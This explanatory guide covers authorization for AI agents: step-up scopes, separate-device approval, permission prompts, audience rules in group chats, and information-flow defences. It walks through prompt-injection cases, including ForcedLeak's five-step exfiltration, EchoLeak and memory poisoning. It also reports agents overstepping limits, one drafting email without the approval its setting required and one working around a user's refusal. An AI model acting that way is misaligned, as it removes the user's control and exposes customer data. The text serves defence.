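The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach their tools, has a similarly named procedure for a different problem. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, describes a "Step-Up Authorization Flow" for tokens that lack a scope. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as permission to read orders.

Suppose the agent has a token for reading orders and tries to pay a refund. The server refuses and names the scope that refunds need. The agent's software then asks for a new token with

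scopes requested before ∪ scopes the server now requires,

where ∪ combines the two lists. The server should name everything the refund needs in one reply, so that Dana doesn't face several consent screens for one refund. The agent's software should give up after a few attempts.

| | RFC 9470 | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | A strong or recent enough login | A permission |
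| Error | `insufficient_user_authentication` | `insufficient_scope` |
| What the agent's software asks for | A new login | Wider access |

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells login software, warns against confusing an out-of-date login with missing scopes. If Dana's login is out of date and the agent's software responds by asking for more scopes, the agent could gain power when nobody has shown that Dana is at her desk. The protocol's list of supporting standards doesn't include RFC 9470, so a server has no standard way to demand a fresh login through it. The shop has to enforce that on its own login page.

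Some programs don't support requests for more permissions during a conversation. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports having to log out completely and start again to grant one more scope. People who expect this may well grant every permission at the start.

### Confirming on a separate device

The agent can't open a login page for a customer who is on the telephone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, usually shortened to CIBA, describe how she can log in on one device while she uses the service through another:

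1. The agent's software sends the login provider an identifier for the customer, such as her phone number, and can specify the strength of login it wants.
2. The provider returns a reference number and sends a prompt to her smartphone.
3. She logs in on the smartphone and agrees or refuses.
4. If she agrees, the agent's software receives the tokens. Depending on the setup, it keeps asking until they are ready, waits for a notice and collects them, or has the provider deliver them directly.

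An impostor could call the shop and give the real customer's number, which would make a prompt appear on her phone. To help her notice the fraud, the agent's software can include a "binding message" in the prompt, such as a short random code. The agent reads the code aloud, and the customer approves the prompt only if her phone shows the same code. A customer who isn't talking to the shop has no code to compare and should refuse. But the check can fail if the impostor is also on the phone with her and reads her the code.

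CIBA can also require a secret user code before the provider sends any prompt, which stops strangers from flooding her phone. But she has to give that code to the shop, where the model might read it.

### Keeping passwords and codes out of the chat

Anything a customer types into the chat normally becomes part of the text the model reads, and the shop may log it. If she types her password there, anyone who can read the logs can use it. Hidden instructions in a document the model reads later might also get the model to repeat the password.

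Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from using forms in the agent's program to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. Servers must send the user to a web page instead. The agent's program must show her the full address, get her consent before opening the page, and open it in a way that prevents both the program and the model from seeing what she types.

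One-time codes also fit the protocol's description of secrets that "grant access or authorize transactions". A code in a log is less dangerous than a password, because it stops working once used. The shop should still collect codes on a separate page if it can, since someone else might use a code before the customer does.

A user who clicks "accept" has only agreed to open the page. The server must separately check whether she finished and who she is. Suppose Omar, the outside designer, asks the agent to connect to the shop's accounting service. The agent gives him a login link, and he sends it to Dana. She logs in, thinking she is connecting her own account. If the server assumes that Omar followed the link, it stores Dana's accounting access under his name. The Model Context Protocol requires the server to confirm that the person who completes the login is the one who started the request.

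### Why a login is not an approval

A login is evidence of who is there, while an approval expresses that person's consent to a particular action.

Suppose Dana pastes in a supplier's email containing hidden instructions that lead the agent to request a change of bank details. The order system requires a fresh login. Dana assumes her session has expired, touches her security key and goes back to reading. The shop now has strong proof that Dana was present, even though she never agreed to the change.

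When Dana asks for a refund in the public web chat without logging in, she has consented to the payment, but the agent's software has no proof that she is Dana.

For risky actions, the shop needs both and has to tie them together. WorkOS recommends requiring a fresh login for the approval and making it valid only once, for a short time, and for the same user, operation and inputs. If the approval left out the inputs, the agent could get Dana's consent to a $40 refund and then use it to pay $400.

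CIBA can collect a login and an approval in one prompt. South expects binding messages to give users "rich context" about what the agent wants to do. That seems optimistic, because Fernandez and colleagues recommend short messages in plain characters, meant mainly to help users match the two devices. The shop should show Dana the amount, the order and the receiving card on the approval screen itself.

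### What happened in five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They classified each system by three features:

- **How users specify their rules.** The options range from having no say, through plain language and fixed choices such as "always" or "never", to writing program code.
- **How the system derives its internal rules.** An AI model may guess them from the user's request or translate what the user wrote. Other systems translate the rules with ordinary software or use them exactly as the user set them.
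- **How the system enforces the rules.** Some systems rely on the agent to comply or have a second model review its actions. Others use ordinary software or ask the user each time.

Twelve of the 21 enforced rules predictably, through ordinary software or the user's own decision. None did this while also defining the rules formally and requiring little effort from the user. Only one considered malicious users in a shared system. Most of this research is therefore about protecting users from their own agents, but the shop also has to protect itself from some of its users.

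Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They granted permissions, assigned tasks under each available setting, and then withdrew the permissions to see whether each agent lost access.

| Agent | How users control it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It created an email draft under "Needs approval" without asking |
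| Claude Cowork | Prompts during a task | Users couldn't withdraw an old session's access to a folder |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that needs permission | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail, which required permission in chat mode |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional review by a model | The review covered every tool in the session or none |

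The email draft is the most troubling result because the "Needs approval" setting should have triggered a check and didn't. The Claude chatbot's log marked the call as needing no approval, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times. A draft does little harm by itself, but a user who chose that setting couldn't tell which other actions the agent might exempt. These products change quickly, and Anthropic has since begun making automatic review the default in most Claude apps. The shop should test its approval settings after every update by requesting an action that should trigger a prompt.

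### Whether people read the prompts

Even a prompt that appears reliably may not get much attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

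An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support replacing prompts with that check. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so Dana might be more careful with the shop's money. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask her rarely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people can be more critical of some requests than others.

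Users may turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompts didn't explain what the command would do.

Better approval prompts can help, especially when an action looks harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The file name and recipient look fine, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

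The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
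| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The overall pattern is clearer. People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they took about twice as long. Even with the best prompt, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The shop therefore can't substitute Dana's approval for a limit on refunds.

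A refusal can also fail if the agent works around it. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If Dana refuses a $400 refund, the agent shouldn't be able to give the customer $400 in store credit instead. The shop's software should apply her refusal to every tool that could produce the same result.

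### Returning to lower access

Under the Model Context Protocol's rule for combining scopes, each step-up adds permissions without removing the old ones. By the end of the day, Dana's token may allow everything she has needed since the morning. This saves her from repeated consent screens, but a malicious email she pastes in at five o'clock can lead the agent to misuse permissions she needed only at ten.

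Bertocci and Campbell describe a useful alternative, in which the agent's software keeps both the old token and the stronger one, so it can use the stronger token for the refund and then return to the old one for routine questions. The stronger token can also expire sooner. Even if it expires after ten minutes, the agent could make other large payments in that time, so a single-use approval is safer for those.

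Access should also fall when Dana moves to a channel that allows less. If she starts in the staff chat and continues by email, the agent's software should apply the email channel's limits from her first email. It should also start a new conversation and carry over only what the email channel allows, because the old conversation history may contain a customer's payment records, which the model could repeat by email.

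A handover to another person creates a similar problem. Suppose the agent passes a customer in the web chat to Ben, who looks up several orders and then hands the conversation back to the agent. The customer must not inherit Ben's permissions or see his search results. If Ben takes over a conversation that Dana began, the software should apply his tier from his first message, even if the agent is halfway through a task for her.

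### Tasks that outlast the login

Dana might ask the agent to chase unpaid invoices overnight. Her access token could expire before the agent finishes, so the agent's software may use a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, reports that the protocol's July revision clarified how programs can request refresh tokens, partly because agents' tasks can take so long. The protocol doesn't require the login server to issue one.

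Like an access token, a refresh token doesn't show that Dana is still there. If the agent needs her agreement to cancel a debt, it can ask her through CIBA. As South points out, the agent can send a request to the user's phone and carry on with other work while it waits. If Dana is asleep and the request expires, the agent should leave the debt in place until she answers a new one.

### Withdrawing access while the agent is working

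The shop may have to withdraw access in the middle of a task, perhaps because Dana's laptop has been stolen. Some services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. If the agent's software got a one-hour token at 2:00 and the shop suspends Dana's account at 2:05, such a service will keep accepting the token until 3:00. The shop can reduce this delay by issuing shorter-lived tokens, or by having the service check with the login server that a token is still active.

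To remove an agent permanently, South wants organisations to delete its identity as well as cancel its current credentials, and to pass the deletion on to every connected system. Otherwise a forgotten account might let someone start the agent again.

The software should check a user's permissions again just before it carries out each queued action. Suppose Dana approves 40 small refunds, and the shop suspends her account after the software has paid 12. If the software checked her permissions only when it queued the refunds, it will pay the other 28 too.

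*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes using a version number, or "epoch", that goes up whenever an agent's authority changes. In the paper's example, software approves a trade under epoch 41 and queues it. The agent's trading limit then falls, which starts epoch 42. When the trade reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it because its epoch is out of date. The trade needs a complete new authorization before it can go ahead.

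### When evidence about the agent lapses

In Shajari's example, a trading agent was tested in normal market conditions, and then the market became much more volatile. The agent, its credentials and the written policy are unchanged, but the tests are no longer evidence that it can trade safely. Shajari would reduce its authority automatically, for example by lowering its limits or requiring a person's approval, and restore the authority when new evidence justified it.

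Testing an agent provides a different kind of assurance from a user's login. If the shop replaces the agent's model, its tests of the old model may no longer justify letting the agent pay $1,000 refunds. The shop could lower the cap to $50 until it has tested the new model. Dana's security key would still prove who she is, but it wouldn't make the agent more reliable, so logging in again shouldn't raise the cap. The lower cap belongs in the mapping rule's list of what the agent may ever do.

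Shajari published the proposal in November 2026 and has tested it only in simulated trading. The proposal also depends on someone recording which evidence supports each permission and noticing when that evidence stops applying. The shop would notice a new model much more easily than a gradual shift in what customers ask for. If it missed such a shift, the agent could keep its old authority long after its work had stopped resembling what was tested.

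## Group conversations and text written by outsiders

Suppose Dana logs in with her security key and asks the agent in a staff chat room why a customer's refund is late. The shop knows who she is and what she may see. But everyone in the room can read the reply, and the customer may have written some of the text the agent reads to produce it. If the shop sets the agent's permissions based only on Dana, it ignores the other people in the room and the customer.

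### Who will read the reply

The audience of a reply is everyone who can read it. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent uses the officer's access, so it can reveal salaries to channel members who have no right to see them.

Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, proposes that software identify the audience before the agent retrieves anything. The software works out which records everyone in the audience may see and gives the agent a credential that reaches only those records. In the officer's channel, the agent would never fetch the salaries. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but restricting access before retrieval is the right order, because a filter that examines the finished reply has to recognise a salary however the model phrases it.

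The shop could instead tell the model who is in the conversation and rely on it to decide what to share. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in a similar role. Each model guarded protected information, such as a salary database, while simulated users with different access rights asked for it. Some falsely claimed to have permission. The paper scored each model on privacy, or how well it withheld information from users without access, and on utility, or how well it served users with access.

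| Model | Privacy (out of 100) | Utility (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

Privacy scores also tended to fall as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and a staff chat room may run for years. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorization outside the model.

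*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in shared virtual worlds, reports that access to several users' profiles helped models work out who people were talking about. But with that access, the models also made more use of information that nobody had revealed in the conversation.

### Three members and a guest

Suppose Dana, Ben and the administrator, Priya, share a room with the agent. This table's last two columns show what the agent may use in a reply to the whole room before and after Omar, the outside designer, joins.

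| Records | Dana | Ben | Priya | Reply to these three | Reply once Omar joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product photos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment histories | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shift schedules | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

With three members, the agent can use three of the five kinds of record, because Ben and Dana each lack access to one kind.

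When Omar joins, only the product photos remain available. The other three can no longer discuss late parcels with the agent, although their own permissions have not changed.

A large room can restrict the agent's access almost as much as a guest does, even when no guest is present. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of being allowed to see any given record, independently of the others. Everyone in a ten-person room may then see about 60% of the records (0.95¹⁰), but everyone in a fifty-person room may see only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). Real permissions overlap more, because colleagues often have the same role. The agent might lose no access in a room of fifty warehouse workers, but in a room for the whole company it would have little beyond public information.

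The shop can recover much of the lost usefulness by changing where the answer goes. The agent can reply to Dana privately, or it can post a link in the group to the record in the order system, which checks each person's permissions when they open it. The link is better if new members can read old messages. When Omar joins in April, he can read a written answer that was appropriate for everyone in the group in March, but the order system won't let him open the record.

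The audience rule also makes account linking more important, because the software has to check the permissions of everyone in the conversation, not just the requester's. If it can't match a chat account to a member of staff, it should treat that person as a guest.

### Mattermost's sharing step

Mattermost leaves part of this decision to the person who asked. An administrator gives each tool one of three settings:

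| Setting | In a private message | In a channel |
|---|---|---|
| "ask" | The requester approves each call | The requester approves each call, then decides whether to share the result |
| "auto_run_in_dm" | The tool runs automatically | The same as "ask" |
| "auto_run_everywhere" | The tool runs automatically | The tool runs automatically, and everyone can see the result |

The middle setting suits a tool that searches Dana's own email. The results are harmless when only she can see them, but they could embarrass her or a customer if they appeared in a shared room. Mattermost applies this setting by default to its built-in tools for searching and reading messages.

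After a tool call Dana approved in a channel has run, she chooses "Share" or "Keep Private", and she can't undo sharing. Until she shares the result, her colleagues can see which tool ran but not the inputs. Earlier versions showed the inputs as soon as the approval request appeared, so a customer's name could leak before Dana had decided anything.

If Dana keeps a result private, Mattermost hides it from everyone else, and according to its documentation, the agent's public reply won't leak the contents. But the agent can use the result when it prepares that reply, so this protects the record less than never fetching it for a public reply would.

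The sharing step is more flexible than Kolhe's rule. Dana can show Ben one payment record to settle a customer's problem, even though he has no general access to payment histories. But she may not know what Ben is allowed to see, or notice that Omar has joined. The shop could combine the two approaches by having its software list the members who lack access before she shares a record, and block sharing of the most sensitive records.

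### ForcedLeak and EchoLeak

An agent can also disclose data to somebody who isn't in the conversation at all. In September 2025, the security company Noma published a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. It affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that stores enquiries from a public web form as sales leads. The attack went like this:

1. An anonymous visitor submits the form with instructions hidden in one of the fields.
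2. Salesforce stores the text with the company's other customer data.
3. An employee later asks the agent an ordinary question about that lead.
4. The agent reads the visitor's text, treats the instructions as part of its task and collects other customer data.
5. The agent includes the data in a web address, and the software sends it to the visitor's server when it loads that address.

Salesforce had a list of trusted domains that should have prevented the last step. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. Noma's researchers confirmed in a test that they could extract data such as email addresses.

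A stronger login wouldn't have helped. The employee was who they claimed to be, had access to the records and asked a reasonable question. The visitor never sent the agent a message, but benefited from the employee's access by leaving text where the agent would later read it. The web form was a channel to the agent, though the company probably hadn't thought of it as one.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and by 8 September Salesforce had secured the expired domain and stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also advises companies to search their leads for suspicious instructions. That is sensible because the fix limits where output can go but does not help the model distinguish a visitor's instructions from an employee's. Text already in the system could still lead an agent to alter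 a record or give an employee a false answer.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes the same pattern in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with an email instead of the web form. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The data left through a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot's rules allowed, and Microsoft's own service passed it on to the attacker's server. A list of trusted domains can therefore fail even when every domain on it is current. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it, and later analyses found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

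Kolhe presents both flaws as failures to check who would receive the output. This is fair only if the audience includes every computer that receives data, because checking a list of the room's members would have caught neither attack.

### Lowering access to match the text

David C passed on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Combined with the requester's own limits, the rule is:

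effective permissions = requester's permissions ∩ permissions of everyone whose text is in the context

The context is everything the model reads while it works, including earlier messages, documents and the results of tool calls.

The idea resembles a security model that Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s. It gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which represents how far others can rely on it. The model has a strict version and a more flexible one:

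- **Strict integrity:** a program can't read data below its own level or write to data above it.
- **Low-water mark:** a program can read data below its level, but its own level then drops to match. It can no longer write to anything above its new level.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to read a supplier's email. Under strict integrity, an agent working at her level couldn't open it. Under the low-water mark, the agent could read and summarise the email, but doing so would lower its level, so it couldn't change the supplier's bank details afterwards. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agents. A great advantage is that the agent's level drops even if nobody recognises the email as an attack.

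Biba's model protects data from corruption but doesn't keep it secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each piece of data two labels, one for how trustworthy it is and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the lowest trust level among the sources, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Dana and Ben may read one document, and Dana and Priya may read another, only Dana may receive a reply that uses both. The reader label enforces the audience rule, and the trust label keeps a stranger's text from triggering a consequential action.

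### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. For the shop, the permitted pairs might look like this:

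| Properties | What the agent does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reads complaints and looks up the orders for Ben | Change anything or send messages outside the shop |
| A and C | Researches packaging suppliers and fills in their enquiry forms | Read the shop's private records |
| B and C | Pays refunds for Dana, using order records | Read text from outsiders |

ForcedLeak required all three properties, and Salesforce's fix restricted C.

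An agent can sometimes change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by searching the web (A and C), then loses the ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems. It can't switch back in the same session, because its context now contains both the web pages and the private data.

Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) objects in *New prompt injection papers* that A and C can be harmful even without B. For example, if the shop's agent reads email from strangers and can cancel deliveries by order number, one message could lead it to cancel hundreds of deliveries without revealing any private data. Meta says that following the rule isn't enough for security and doesn't replace least privilege. The shop should therefore use the rule to reject the most dangerous designs, but shouldn't assume that a design is safe because it follows the rule.

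The rule can also be too strict. Read literally, it would require supervision whenever a customer asks the agent for a $20 refund, since the agent reads her message, looks up her order and pays money. But if the refund tool works only on her own order and returns money only to the card she used, hidden instructions in her message gain her nothing more. The shop needs the extra caution when the agent reads text from someone else.

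### Keeping the agent useful

The main objection to all these rules is that outsiders write much of what a useful agent has to read. Ben's job is to handle complaints. If reading one complaint reduces the agent to a stranger's permissions, the agent can't look up the order the complaint is about.

Researchers have found the same problem. According to *Kairos* (2026), labelling the agent's whole context taints much of what the agent produces, while tracking individual values through a language model is still unsolved. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) argues that if an agent operates a computer through its screen, treating the entire screen as untrusted would protect the agent but make it useless.

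One response, described in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, is to mask only the parts of a page that other users could have written. The agent may be unable to read a button if the software masks too much. But if the software misses something, an attacker's text reaches the model and the guarantee fails, so it should mask anything doubtful.

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that can store untrusted text outside the main model's context. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format. If a customer sent a complaint, Ben's agent might receive only "late", "damaged" or "missing". The customer could still lie about the damage, but couldn't use the complaint to give the agent new instructions.

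With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. When the policies were enforced on both FIDES and a basic agent, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average with OpenAI's o1 model. With the policies switched off, its extra machinery reduced the tasks completed by 6.3%. Hiding text therefore makes the agent somewhat less capable, but the agent can still do more than it could if every untrusted document restricted it. A fixed format doesn't suit every task, though. If Dana asks the agent to carry out whatever a supplier's email requests, the agent has to read the email itself.

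The shop could also limit what each piece of text may influence. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from PDFs and post a report in a particular code repository. The agent may use text from the PDFs to fill in the tables and the report, but not to choose the repository. Similarly, the shop's agent could use a complaint to fill in the reason for a refund, but not to set the amount or choose the card that receives it.

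Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and their system accepted no unsafe ones. In a separate test that treated all sources as equally trusted, the system accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They haven't yet tested complete attacks or attackers who adapt to the system. But the approach fits Ben's work much better than lowering his permissions for the whole conversation, because he can keep using the order system after he reads a complaint.

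Sometimes a sensitive value legitimately comes from an outsider, as when a supplier changes banks. *PerMIT* (2026) lets an agent use such a value in a sensitive action only if the user confirms that exact value. Dana can check that the new account number matches the one in the email, but not that the supplier sent the email, so before confirming it, she should call the supplier on a number the shop already has.

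### Who may start the agent and whose text it reads

OpenClaw has separate settings for who can start the agent and whose text it receives. Suppose Omar is allowed to write in a staff room but not to give the agent orders. If Ben replies to a message from Omar and mentions the agent, Ben starts the agent, but Omar's message may reach the model as part of the conversation.

OpenClaw's "contextVisibility" setting controls this additional text:

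- With "all", the default, the agent receives quoted messages and thread history from anyone.
- With "allowlist", it receives such text only from approved senders.
- With "allowlist_quote", it also receives one message that the requester has explicitly quoted.

If Ben quotes Omar's suggestion and asks the agent what it thinks, the "allowlist" setting removes the suggestion, so the agent can't assess it. The "allowlist_quote" setting keeps the quoted suggestion but leaves out Omar's other messages. The shop could choose "allowlist_quote" and treat the quoted message as untrusted.

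OpenClaw doesn't count a report as a security bypass if it shows only that the model can see text from an unapproved sender. This is reasonable, since seeing the text does no harm unless the agent uses Ben's permissions to follow instructions in it.

Filtering by sender fails if Ben pastes a stranger's email into his own message. Clinton suggests a better test, which is to treat text as untrusted if an attacker could plausibly have written or altered it. By that test, a customer's note is untrusted even when the agent reads it from the shop's own order database.

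### Memory shared between tiers

An agent's long-term memory can carry text between tiers in both directions. If the agent remembers a payment history it looked up for Dana, it may repeat those details to a visitor in the public chat. A visitor can also plant a false note, such as "Accounts has approved refunds to new cards", which the agent later reads while working for Dana. She might never see the note that influenced how the agent handled her request.

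By default, OpenClaw puts all private messages to an agent into one shared session. This is convenient for an owner who switches between a phone and a laptop, but unsafe for a shop whose customers and staff write to the same agent. A setting called "per-channel-peer" gives each sender on each channel a separate session, and OpenClaw's security audit recommends this separation when it detects several people writing to the agent. But separate sessions don't protect a memory file that they can all use. The shop also has to separate stored memories by tier and by customer, much as Claude Tag separates its private channels.

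The agent often stores a summary instead of the original text, which makes it easy to lose track of the source. For example, it might combine Dana's instructions with a stranger's web form in a single note that looks like its own work. Under the rule in *ClawMMU* (2026), a note takes the lowest authority of anything that went into it, so this one would have only the web form's authority. ClawMMU also separates memories by owner and purpose unless somebody permits sharing. Restoring an agent from a saved copy could bring back a note that the shop had stopped trusting, so the software needs to withdraw that trust again after the restoration.

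*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a way to raise a memory's authority that requires support from at least two independent parties, who must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separately administered organisations. A stranger therefore can't make a claim more trustworthy by submitting it from ten accounts on one website.

The shop can avoid some of this work by not relying on the agent's memory for important decisions. Bank details, approvals and refund limits belong in the order system, where software can check who changes them. The agent can then look up the current value whenever it needs one, and use its memory for less sensitive details, such as Dana's preference for short summaries.
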